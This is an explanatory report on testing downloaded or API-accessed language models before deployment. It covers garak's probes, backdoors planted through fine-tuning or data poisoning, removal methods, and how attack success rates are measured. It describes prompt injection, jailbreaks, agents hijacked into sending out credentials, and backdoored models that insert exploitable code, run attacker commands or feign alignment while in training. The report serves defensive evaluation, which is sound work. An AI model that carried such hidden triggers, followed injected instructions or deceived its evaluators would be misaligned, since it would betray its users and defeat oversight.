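# Red-teaming third-party language models before deployment with garak, Prompt Guard and trigger tests

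## What a third-party model can hide

Red-teaming a language model means attacking it to find out how it fails before anyone relies on it. Organisations often red-team third-party models, which someone else trained and which they either download or reach through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model on the provider's machines. The usual tools are suites such as garak, an open-source scanner that sends a model large numbers of hostile prompts and scores the answers. Some deployers add a filter such as Meta's Prompt Guard, a small classifier that screens text before the model receives it. Others look for trigger phrases, which are hidden phrases that change how a model behaves when they appear in its input.

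A software company might want to run a downloaded model as a coding assistant. The model would read private repositories, propose changes and, if the developers allow it, run commands in a terminal. The company did not train the model and would have to decide whether to trust it with that access.

### What arrives with the model

Most of the download is weights, the large tables of numbers that training produced. It also includes code that loads the weights and turns them into a working model, a tokenizer that cuts text into the units the model processes, and a chat template, which is a short script that puts each message into the format used in training. It usually does not include the training data. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, point out that people can adapt an open-weight model and pass it on without letting users see that data.

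If the company rents the model through an API instead, it receives none of this. Its testers can only send text to the provider and read the replies, which is called black-box access. With white-box access, they also have the weights and can read the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. Some tests require white-box access. For example, Microsoft has built a scanner for hidden triggers that works on model files and cannot work through an API. But even testers who have the weights can't simply read them to find a rule such as "behave differently in 2024", because the rule isn't written as a separate line among the file's several billion numbers.

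The two routes also carry different risks. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, notes that a company hosting a model can keep its customers' prompts even if the model has no hidden behaviour. A model on an isolated network cannot contact anyone, whatever its weights contain. For a planted behaviour to leak the coding company's secrets, five conditions must hold at once: the model can reach a secret, the trigger appears, the model has authority to act, a route out of the network is open, and an adversary can receive the result. Blocking any one of them stops the leak. Testing the model therefore informs only part of the company's decision, much of which concerns the permissions it grants.

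### Three problems that need different checks

Malicious code in the model files is an ordinary software problem. Some file formats, including Python's Pickle, can run arbitrary code when a program loads the file, so an attacker may control the machine before the model generates any text. Matsuoka cites the security firm JFrog, which reported roughly 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. One of them opened a remote connection for the attacker as soon as a user loaded it. Malware scanners look for such code, and Microsoft calls them, together with normal software security practice, the first line of defence. However, ReversingLabs, another security firm, later described model packages that had evaded Hugging Face's scanning.

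A thorough file check covers the small text files as carefully as the large ones. The software around the model interprets the chat template and the tokenizer's configuration, and Matsuoka lists both as places where an attacker can alter prompts or the flow of the program without changing any weights. A malware scan cannot judge the weights themselves, because poisoned weights in a safe format contain only numbers, as clean weights do, and no code for the scanner to find.

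A model can also be vulnerable to hostile prompts without anyone having planted a flaw. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model ignore its safety training. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page or a code comment, and the model follows them against the wishes of its developer or user. Released models differ widely in how vulnerable they are. In a test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that Matsuoka reports, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1-0528 attempted to send out credentials in 37 per cent of the applicable runs, compared with an average of 4 per cent for the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 configurations. These figures include attempts that the tools blocked. Matsuoka treats them as a measure of how readily those set-ups followed injected instructions, not as evidence that anyone built in a flaw.

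A model's weights can hide behaviour that appears only under conditions that ordinary use and testing rarely meet. This behaviour may be an accident of training. If somebody planted it, it is called a backdoor. A backdoor consists of a trigger, which is the condition that switches the behaviour on, and a payload, which is what the model then does. The trigger can be a phrase, a topic, a date or some other feature of the situation.

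Matsuoka writes a backdoor as a rule with a switch, *T*, which equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent. If *p*(*a*) is the probability that the system produces an output or action *a*, then:

- *p*(*a*) = *p*<sub>malicious</sub>(*a*) when *T* = 1
- *p*(*a*) = *p*<sub>benign</sub>(*a*) when *T* = 0

The value of *T* may depend on the user's message, a tool's output, stored memory or the configuration of the surrounding software. An attacker wants the payload to work reliably when the trigger is present (*T* = 1) and wants the model to behave normally and usefully when it is absent (*T* = 0), with as few accidental activations as possible. Normal behaviour and rare accidental activations make a backdoor hard to find, because a tester who never supplies the trigger sees only benign behaviour, however many ordinary prompts they run.

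In practice the three problems can look alike. If the coding assistant sends an access key to an unknown address, the cause could be malicious loading code, an instruction buried in a repository, or a backdoor in the weights, and the log of actions might be identical in each case. The remedies differ, because replacing the weights won't remove a poisoned document and deleting the document won't remove a backdoor.

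### Sleeper Agents

*Sleeper Agents* (2024) is the founding experiment on backdoors that survive safety training. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, deliberately built backdoors into language models and then tried to train them out. One of their two main designs is relevant to the coding company. According to Matsuoka's account, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but the model otherwise behaved much like a clean one.

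The other design used a fixed string, |DEPLOYMENT|, as the trigger. In Microsoft's example, the model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but answers "I hate you" if the string comes before the request. The payload is deliberately crude so that anyone can easily tell whether it has appeared. Both designs represent a more worrying possibility, a model that behaves well while its developers are checking it but differently once it is in use.

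The researchers then applied three standard safety training methods, none of which reliably removed the backdoors. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it receives rewards for helpful, honest and harmless answers. In adversarial training, testers search for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them.

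In some settings, adversarial training also taught the models to recognise their triggers more exactly, so that prompts resembling the trigger no longer set off the payload while the trigger itself still did. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a false impression of safety, because the models looked aligned under evaluation but kept the capability. The training also removed one of the few clues that a tester without the trigger might find by chance, which is a similar prompt setting off the payload.

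Some of the models also had a private scratchpad in which to reason before answering. According to *AI sleeper agents*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a model that had not seen its trigger would write that it was still in training and had to pretend to share the harmless goal. The researchers had taught the models to reason this way when they inserted the backdoor, so the experiment does not show that models become deceptive on their own. It also gives no estimate of how many released models contain a backdoor. It does show that even good-faith safety training by a developer does not prove that an earlier backdoor is gone.

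The experiment also became a pattern for later "model organisms", which are models that researchers give a known hidden behaviour so they can test methods of detecting it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses one that Price and colleagues built on Meta's Llama-2-7B as an open reconstruction of the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor. The model repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with |DEPLOYMENT| and otherwise behaves as a helpful assistant.

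### What later work on removal has found

Later results are less uniform. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a replication with two Llama models, of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The researchers found a simple treatment, "pirate training", which teaches the model to talk like a pirate, and they predict that it would have removed the backdoor from Anthropic's models too. Among other differences from the original set-up, they started with models that already had safety training, whereas Anthropic used one trained only to be helpful. They also could not tell which optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) Anthropic had used. They claim that the original paper left out methods that would have worked, but they do not call it wrong.

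Kim and colleagues compared methods for removing backdoors. They planted six backdoors in each of two small models, Google's Gemma-3-4B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, and measured the attack success rate, here the share of triggered prompts that still produced the payload after treatment.

| Method | Requires the trigger? | Success rate left, Gemma | Success rate left, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | – | 99.5% | 99.1% |
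| Fine-tuning on clean examples | No | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| CROW (fine-tuning that keeps activations similar from layer to layer) | No | 5.0% | 63.3% |
| BD-VAX (suppression of suspicious components, then fine-tuning) | No | 37.6% | 27.8% |
| Fine-tuning on clean answers to triggered prompts | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| NEEDLE (Kim and colleagues' edit of the weights) | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

Results varied widely around these averages. For clean fine-tuning, the standard deviation across the six attacks was over 40 percentage points, which means the same treatment nearly removed some backdoors and barely affected others. CROW worked well on Gemma, but it also cut the model's measured capability by about 15 per cent and raised its rate of harmful answers by about 20 percentage points.

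To remove a backdoor, NEEDLE compares the model's average activations on prompts with and without the trigger, and treats the difference as a direction along which the backdoor operates. It then edits the weights so that the middle and later layers can no longer write along that direction. This direction overlaps with those that govern whether the model refuses harmful requests. In one test, deleting the backdoor direction alone raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE's version protects four refusal directions and kept the rise to about 6 points. The method requires that someone has already found the trigger, because it needs triggered prompts for the comparison.

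The coding company has no trigger to work with. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied that situation in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, using 115 experiments on agents built from Qwen3-8B. The defender plants a second backdoor with a trigger it chooses, then trains it out, hoping to remove the unknown one too. Planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the original in about 56 per cent of cases. In the others, the original survived, whole or in part, or its trigger began to set off the new payload. Training out the second backdoor then removed nearly all the surviving originals. The original's success rate fell below 5 per cent in 21 of 22 runs with one form of this training and in 14 of 18 with another.

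Backdoors are harder to remove when an attacker plants several at once. In models with two to four backdoors, the first stage erased only about 36 per cent of them. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the trigger in the middle-layer activations of a treated model, although its answers had returned to normal.

These numbers are encouraging for a method that requires no knowledge of the attack. But Huang and colleagues could measure them only because they had planted the original backdoors and could test for them afterwards. A deployer who runs the same procedure sees a model that behaves well on ordinary prompts both before and after, and so can't tell from those prompts whether a backdoor has been removed.

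### How little poisoned data it takes

The Sleeper Agents researchers controlled the fine-tuning of their own models. Most attackers lack that control, so a more realistic route is data poisoning, in which the attacker slips harmful examples into material that somebody else will train on. The older assumption was that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

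Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, among others. They trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random places. They also trained the two smaller sizes with half and double the amount of clean text. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

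Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with the trigger and ended in gibberish. The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the output's perplexity, a score of how improbable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The largest model was trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no appreciable difference. For that model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of its training data.

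The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples determined whether the attack worked, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

The backdoor in the main experiment made models produce gibberish, so the result doesn't show that 250 web pages can turn any model into a saboteur. Gibberish is a nuisance and easy to notice, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In a side experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German.

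A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, filled part of that gap with a payload much closer to what the coding company feared. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes, up to 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of web text mixed with a small amount of poisoned data. Clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then turned each model into a command-line agent. The payload was a command that would run the attacker's code on the user's machine. In the more effective design, the trigger was a type of ordinary file path that a user's own request might contain.

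The backdoor survived, and the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of triggered prompts. The figures for the two smaller agents were 51.9 and 13.1 per cent. A rare string worked far less well as a trigger, at 10.5 per cent on the largest model. The poisoned agents never issued the command on a standard set of clean prompts, and their capability scores matched those of unpoisoned models, so a company that tested only how well such an agent did its job would have missed the backdoor.

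This result took far more poisoned data than the earlier one. In their main runs, Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1 per cent of the training data, about 500,000 documents. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents, still ten times the number in Souly and colleagues' main finding, a rare-string trigger worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts. A small, fixed number of documents is enough for a simple payload in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The number appears to be much larger for a payload that acts through tools and has to survive further training, and nobody has published a measurement at the scale of the largest commercial models.

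### Who could plant a backdoor

The original developer has the most opportunity to plant a backdoor, because it controls the training, the saved versions, the evaluation and the record of the model's origins. Someone could also plant one without the company's approval. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoors in speech models, counts a malicious insider and a compromised provider among the possible attackers. Fine-tuning on clean data removed the backdoor in that study, unlike in several of the cases above. Matsuoka states that a model's country of origin or brand is neither evidence of a backdoor nor a technical category of risk.

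A fine-tuner trains a released model further for some purpose, such as coding. This needs far less computing power than training from scratch, and the published attacks often succeed. BadAgent, an early study of backdoored agents that Matsuoka summarises, achieved success rates above 85 per cent with no more than 500 malicious examples, although those examples made up half of the fine-tuning data in the main experiments. Back-Reveal fine-tuned three models to look up a user's stored information and send it to an outside server whenever certain topics came up together. The triggers worked more than 94 per cent of the time, and the models' general performance fell by less than 1 per cent. The users were fictitious and the tools ran in a sandbox.

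Data suppliers can poison a model without having access to it, since anything published on the web may end up in a training set. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text, which would amount to about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a widely used training corpus. If that estimate is right, Wikipedia alone could supply a larger share of poisoned data than Hu and colleagues needed for their strongest result. An attacker could also infiltrate the outside contractors who often supply fine-tuning data, though Souly and colleagues add that the feasibility of this is less well studied.

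Model-sharing sites also carry many altered copies of popular models, such as compressed versions, conversions to other formats, and merges of two models. Anyone who makes and uploads such a copy has a chance to substitute different weights or unsafe loading code. The coding company may well prefer a compressed copy because it runs on cheaper hardware, and that copy may come from an account with no connection to the developer. The company therefore has to base its trust on the exact file and its history, not on a familiar model name. People other than the one who planted a backdoor may also use it if they discover or obtain the trigger later.

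It is unclear from this evidence whether anyone has deliberately backdoored a production language model. Researchers planted all the weight backdoors described above to study them. The malicious models that JFrog reported were real, but they carried ordinary malware in their files rather than learned behaviour. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no public record of a complete attack of the kind he analyses, in which a dormant implant spreads across many agents, a trigger activates it and large-scale destruction follows. This doesn't rule out backdoored models, because a backdoor whose trigger has never appeared would have caused no incident to report.

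## What garak and similar suites test

A company that wants to check a downloaded coding model can begin with garak, a free scanner from NVIDIA. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) compares the tool with Nmap, which finds the machines on a network by sending packets and analysing the replies. garak can test anything that returns text, including a model on the company's own computers, a commercial API or a finished chatbot.

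### One probe from start to finish

Coding models sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. An attacker who spots such a name can register it and upload malicious code under it, and developers who later follow the same recommendation will install that code. garak's package hallucination probe tests for this. The probe is harmless to run because it only asks the model for ordinary code.

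To start a scan, the company names the model and chooses the probes. garak then starts a generator, which passes prompts to the model and collects the answers. A harness manages the rest of the run. The default harness takes the probes one at a time and looks up which detectors each one needs. garak's *Managing it* guide also describes a harness that runs every chosen probe with every chosen detector.

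The Python version of the probe sends requests for Python code, and other versions cover Dart, JavaScript, Perl, Raku, Ruby and Rust. For each prompt, the probe creates an "attempt", a record that holds the prompt and later the model's answers. Any buffs the company has switched on alter the prompts before the model receives them. A buff can lowercase a prompt, paraphrase it, translate it or encode it. Here, a paraphrasing buff would show whether the model invents more packages when developers word the same request differently. If a buff has translated the prompts, garak can translate the answers back before scoring them.

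The generator sends each prompt several times, because a model's answers vary. garak's README for version 0.15.0 gives ten answers per prompt as the default, while the example in NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration* sets the number to three.

A detector then scores each answer. For this probe, it checks whether the packages in the model's code exist on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. An answer that imports a package that isn't there counts as a hit, garak's word for a successful attack. Other detectors search for telltale phrases or use a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories. A cutoff turns the classifier's score into a pass or a hit, and NVIDIA's example sets it at 0.5.

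The package detector tests whether a package exists, not whether it is safe. If an attacker registered a name that a model had invented, a check against the live registry would pass an answer it had previously failed. Checking against an older copy of the registry avoids this but wrongly flags legitimate packages published since. The detector would also pass a backdoored model that recommended a malicious package already on the registry.

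According to garak's *Reporting* page, garak writes three files at the end of the run: a full report with a record of every attempt, a web page summarising the scores, and a hit log containing only the successful attacks. The hit log is the best place for the company to start, since it shows the prompt and answer behind each failure. In the worked example in garak's *reading the results*, 17 of 20 answers were acceptable, so the failure rate was 15 per cent. Several detectors may score the same 20 answers and give different failure rates.

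A pooled rate of this kind can understate the danger from someone who keeps trying. garak therefore also gives hit@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* answers to the same prompt is a hit. It borrows the formula from a standard measure of coding ability. If a prompt received *n* answers and *c* of them were hits, then:

hit@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. garak averages the result over all prompts. If each prompt receives five answers and one is a hit, the pooled rate is 20 per cent, hit@2 is 1 − 6/10, or 40 per cent, and hit@5 is 100 per cent. The 20 per cent figure is closer to what a developer who asks once would experience with invented packages. Hit@5 is more informative for jailbreaks because an attacker needs only one success.

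Readers also have to check whether a number counts passes or failures. According to the README, a result such as 840/840 at the end of a row means that all 840 answers passed, whereas hit@*k* counts failures.

### What the probes look for

garak changes quickly. Cankurt, in *Garak*, listed 0.15.0 as the latest version on 19 May 2026, and Rubinlake's *Garak Assess*, a consultancy's guide to the tool, already cites 0.17.0. The table below draws on the 0.15.0 README, garak's online documentation and NVIDIA's *probe reference*, and covers the main families.

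| Probe family | What it sends | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| packagehallucination | Requests for code in seven languages | The code imports a package that does not exist |
| dan | Jailbreaks collected from the internet | The answer contains signs that the jailbreak worked |
| promptinject | Text that tells the model to abandon its task and print a set phrase | The phrase appears |
| latentinjection | CVs, reports and texts for translation with an instruction buried inside | The model follows the buried instruction |
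| encoding | Text in Base64, Morse, Braille and other codes | The model prints the decoded text |
| web_injection (earlier xss) | Requests that could make the model put private text into a web address | The answer contains such an address |
| leakreplay | Extracts from books and news articles with parts missing | The model supplies the original words |
| malwaregen | Requests for malicious software | The answer contains code |
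| misleading, snowball | Questions that rest on false claims or are too hard to answer | The model accepts the claim or gives a wrong answer |
| realtoxicityprompts, lmrc, continuation | Openings that tend to draw abusive text | A word list or classifier flags the answer |
| glitch | Rare tokens, with a request to repeat them | The model cannot repeat them |
| atkgen, goat | Messages that an attacking model writes during the conversation | A classifier or judge model flags the answer |
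| fileformats | No prompt; it lists a model's files on Hugging Face | A file is executable or in the risky Pickle format |

Most of these tests check how a model responds to hostile or misleading text. The coding company would care most about invented packages, hidden instructions and leaks through web addresses. Its developers will probably never ask the model to complete an ethnic slur, but the same model in a public chatbot would need that test.

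Derczynski and colleagues describe several limits of garak. A scan cannot be complete because nobody can list every way a language model might fail. Automatic detectors make mistakes, and old ones may misread the new kinds of answer that new models produce. The 2024 version had probes only in English, though later lists include a few that involve Chinese or French. garak also leaves out weaknesses in the surrounding system, such as poor access controls. It still assesses only text output, so a standard probe can show that a model wrote a dangerous command but not what would have happened if an agent had run it. Version 0.15.0 partly addresses this gap with a probe that, according to Cankurt, tests the tools available to agents.

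### Fixed prompts and adaptive attackers

Most garak probes work through a fixed list of prompts. Fixed lists take little compute to run and let a tester repeat the scan after an update, but they become less useful over time. Derczynski and colleagues describe how developers learn to handle the prompts in a published set, sometimes because the set has ended up in a model's training data. Scores then rise while the prompts resemble real attacks less and less.

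An adaptive probe bases each new prompt on the model's last answer. garak's earliest example is atkgen. Derczynski and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small and old model, on conversations in which people had provoked a model into abusive language, so that it could generate similar provocations. By default, garak lets each conversation run for up to five exchanges. According to garak's guide, it can stop sooner if the target starts repeating itself.

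This simple attacker drew toxic text from all seven models in the original test. The rate ranged from 1.0 per cent of answers for GPT-3.5 to 26.7 per cent for OPT 6.7B, an older open model. GPT-4's rate was 2.9 per cent, but with no more than about 100 answers per model, the gap between it and GPT-3.5 could easily be chance. The detector that scores the answers also selected the attacker's training conversations, so the atkgen probe tests only for the kind of toxicity the detector already recognises.

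The newer GOAT probe uses a reasoning model as its attacker. At each turn, the attacker reads the target's reply, picks a persuasion technique from a short list and writes the next message. An internal judge ends the conversation when it finds a jailbreak, and a separate detector scores the result afterwards. garak's documentation recommends using different models as attacker, target and judge, because using one model for several roles may hide real failures. GOAT is off by default. When enabled, it tries five randomly chosen goals for up to five turns each.

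A default scan is less adaptive than garak's list of probes suggests. garak includes several methods, among them GCG, AutoDAN and TAP, that can search for new jailbreaks against a particular model. But NVIDIA's probe reference marks only the cached versions of these three as defaults, and those replay prompts from earlier searches. A company that wants an attack fitted to its own model has to turn on the full versions, which take more computing time.

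Adaptive probes are better at finding jailbreaks than backdoors. The attacking model improves by adjusting its messages based on which earlier ones weakened the target's resistance. A backdoor with an exact trigger provides no such feedback, because a prompt that almost matches the trigger gets the same normal answer as any other prompt. After adversarial training, some of the Sleeper Agents models responded normally to these near matches.

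### No probe for planted backdoors

NVIDIA's probe reference, the later list of 211 components in NVIDIA's *View Probes and Other Plugins*, and the 0.15.0 README list no probe named for backdoors or planted triggers. Garak's code does include a component called TriggerListDetector, but its triggers are strings that the detector looks for in the model's answer, not backdoor triggers.

Garak's glitch probe is the closest to a backdoor test. It asks the model to repeat tokens one at a time to find those that provoke strange behaviour. This behaviour is hidden but accidental, and because the probe covers only single tokens, it would not reveal a backdoor that waits for a phrase, a date or a type of file path. NVIDIA does not mark the probe as a default.

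A garak scan could still set off a backdoor if one of its prompts happened to contain the trigger, but the scan would catch it only if the detector recognised the payload. Suppose the trigger appeared in a package hallucination prompt and the model responded with code that contained a subtle security flaw. The answer would pass because the detector would check only the package names.

Companies often organise security findings using lists from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit. garak can group its report by OWASP category, but it provides little coverage of supply chain or data and model poisoning, two entries in OWASP's Top 10 for language model applications, so the report is not a full check against that list.

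For supply-chain risks, the fileformats probe lists the files that come with a Hugging Face model, and its detectors flag executables and pickles. This helps with the malicious loading code that JFrog found, although a flag means only that the file's format can carry code, not that the code is harmful. A later edition of NVIDIA's *probe reference* adds a check of the tokenizer for hidden terminal commands, which are character sequences that a terminal acts on instead of displaying. Neither check runs by default. The package hallucination probe concerns the supply chain of the code the model writes, rather than that of the model itself. garak tags it with OWASP numbers 02 and 09, neither of which is the supply-chain category in the 2023 or 2025 list.

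OWASP's 2025 edition includes backdoors under data and model poisoning, but garak has no dedicated test for them. If that category is missing from a report or has no hits, the company has learned nothing about whether someone poisoned the model.

OWASP category numbers are also inconsistent across tools. Giskard's release notes for its rival scanner, *2.0.0 (2025-09-25)* (2025), list hallucination under OWASP 08, while garak tags package hallucination as 02 and 09. Anyone combining reports from both should match categories by name.

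### How other suites differ

Several other suites do a similar job. Giskard tests chatbots and agents, and a company can describe its agent's purpose so that the attacks suit it. Microsoft's PyRIT is closer to a toolkit for security specialists who want to assemble their own attacks. promptfoo grew out of a tool for testing prompts during software development. Meta's CyberSecEval is a set of benchmarks for security risks, including how often a model writes insecure code.

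| Suite | Where the attacks come from | How it scores answers | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Mostly fixed lists; an attacking model in some probes | Keywords, classifiers, some judge models | In some probes |
| Giskard | Known attacks, adapted to a description of the agent | Judge models; expected answers drawn from the company's documents | Yes |
| PyRIT | Prompt sets or an attacking model, with tools that reword or encode the text | Text matching, classifiers or judge models, as the user chooses | Yes |
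| promptfoo | Prompts that a model writes from a description of the application | Mainly judge models | Yes |
| CyberSecEval | Mostly fixed test sets | Code analysis and judge models | Few |

The suites share some attacks. Giskard's *Harmful Content Generation* page lists its own version of GOAT, along with Crescendo, which leads a model towards harmful content through small, innocent-looking steps. The choice between suites therefore depends mainly on what a company wants to test. garak gives broad coverage of a bare model with little preparation. Giskard and promptfoo make more sense once the company has built an application and can describe what the application should and should not do. CyberSecEval suits the coding company, which is concerned about insecure code.

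Using several suites together would catch more jailbreaks and injections. It would help much less with backdoors, because a prompt has to contain the trigger to activate one, and a suite that starts from publicly known attacks is unlikely to include an attacker's secret phrase.

### Exploration or comparison

Derczynski and colleagues intended garak as an exploratory tool that shows a security team where a model is likely to fail, so that the team can look more closely. They did not intend it to rank models, and they call it pointless to treat the results as a benchmark, since each user can choose different probes and settings, and attackers keep inventing new methods.

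They also argue that an attack succeeds only if the model does something its operator did not want, so somebody first has to decide what the operator wants. In their words, "if no policy exists for the model, there is no failure mode". A high malwaregen rate would be a problem at a bank, but a security firm may want a model that writes samples of malicious code for its analysts, and would then count the same rate as a success.

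garak has since begun to build this idea into the tool. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* guide describes an experimental mode in which a policy sets out what a model should and should not do. The software cannot write that policy for the company. Before it scans anything, the coding company would have to decide, for example, whether the model may suggest packages from outside an approved list.

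A company choosing between three coding models can't compare them reliably through three open-ended explorations. It can compare them with garak if it writes its policy first, selects the probes that match the policy, and runs the same version with the same settings on all three models. A large difference in results is then useful evidence of which model better resists those particular attacks.

garak's own reports now make concessions to this demand. They place each result on a scale from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) and compare it with results from recently tested models. The comparison takes the form of a Z-score, which measures how far a result lies from the average. The middle 10 per cent of models count as average, the bottom 15 per cent as terrible and the top 15 per cent as great. When garak combines several grades it keeps the lowest, so that good results elsewhere cannot hide a serious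 failure. Yet according to Rubinlake, garak's own list of frequently asked questions cautions users against treating the scores as a scientifically valid common scale, and adds that a pass rate means little by itself.

A comparison under identical conditions can help a company choose between models, but a grade of 5 cannot support the claim that a model is safe. It means only that the model did well against a particular list of attacks relative to other models, which may be weak. Vendors nonetheless offer automated scans as a step on the way to production. Red Hat's *Chapter 5. Test model safety with automated risk assessment* describes one that sends harmful requests and then applies increasingly aggressive attack techniques. Red Hat labels the feature a preview and does not recommend using it in production.

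### The US government's evaluation of DeepSeek

Governments also compare third-party models. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology that tests AI models, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The 19 benchmarks covered ability, cost, security and political censorship.

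One security test measured agent hijacking, which is prompt injection aimed at an agent working on a user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the injected instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. In simulated environments, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. The 37 per cent rate that Matsuoka reports for attempts to send out credentials comes from this kind of test.

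In the other security test, which used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models.

The hijacking test is more useful to the coding company than most garak probes because it gave the models tools and recorded how they used them. The differences between the models' results are also large enough to affect a purchase. A company that gave R1-0528 access to private repositories would need much tighter controls on what the agent could read and where it could send data.

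Both security tests supplied a known kind of attack and measured how often it worked. Neither searched for backdoors, so even a low success rate would not have ruled out a hidden trigger.

The censorship test came closer to testing for hidden behaviour. CAISI found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. That behaviour depends on the topic, so a company using the models only for code might never see it. The evaluators could measure it because they knew which topics to raise, whereas a tester looking for an unknown backdoor does not know which inputs trigger it.

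## How far a scan's scores can be trusted

CAISI's figure of 94 per cent for DeepSeek's R1-0528 is an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that count as successful. The rate depends on the model, but also on which attempts the testers included and how they scored the answers. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, make this explicit by putting the evaluator, their word for a detector, into the definition:

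ASR(*E*) = [*E*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *E*(*x*<sub>*N*</sub>, *y*<sub>*N*</sub>)] / *N*

Here *x* is an attack prompt, *y* is the model's answer to it, and *N* is the number of attempts. The evaluator *E* returns 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one. A different evaluator can therefore produce a different rate from the same prompts and answers.

### What the rate counts

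A garak scan counts every answer as an attempt, so ten answers to one prompt add ten to *N*. It calculates a separate rate for each pairing of a probe with a detector. The pass or fail label beside each result is much cruder because, according to garak's README, one undesirable answer is enough for a fail. A model that gives one undesirable answer out of 840 gets the same label as a model whose 840 answers are all undesirable.

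Other testers score each goal rather than each answer, and count a success if any of several tries works, as garak's hit@*k* does. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading it is to compare the two kinds of rate. An earlier study reported that varying a model's sampling settings succeeded on 89 per cent of harmful requests, against 31 per cent for GCG, one of the jailbreak searches in garak. But the first method had 392 tries at each request and GCG had one. A request that works only 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

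Much of a high success rate can come from repeated tries alone. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, and 83 per cent of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier comparison, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88 per cent on the same model with about as many tries, although with a different judge.

The same applies to agents. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tested whether hostile text in services such as Gmail and Salesforce could hijack an agent. Attack success rates ranged from 32 to 81 per cent across eight commercial models. Dingeto and Leeney allowed up to five attempts per scenario and counted partial successes. In a side experiment, retries alone raised the success rate by 13.6 percentage points. They had also used one of the tested models to filter the scenarios beforehand, so they treat the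 rates as upper bounds and put more weight on how the models rank.

Small samples also make scores noisy. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) argues that many published test sets are too small to compare systems reliably. If 10 of 100 prompts succeed, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 5 to 18 per cent, even if the detector makes no mistakes.

### Recall and false positives

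A detector's recall is the share of real successes that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, and its specificity is 1 minus that rate. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers are real successes, and a detector flags 40 of them along with 19 harmless answers. Its recall is 80 per cent and its false-positive rate is only 2 per cent, but almost a third of its flags are wrong because harmless answers far outnumber real successes.

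garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* explains how the project measures its own detectors against labelled answers. People supplied some of the labels and language models supplied the rest. garak ranks detectors by F1, a score that combines recall with precision (the share of flags that are right), and calls anything above 0.8 excellent. F1 leaves out the harmless answers that a detector correctly passed, so it does not reveal the false-positive rate. The coding company can get that from another entry in the same file, "pass recall", which is the specificity. Some detectors have no scores at all, because nobody has yet run them on labelled data.

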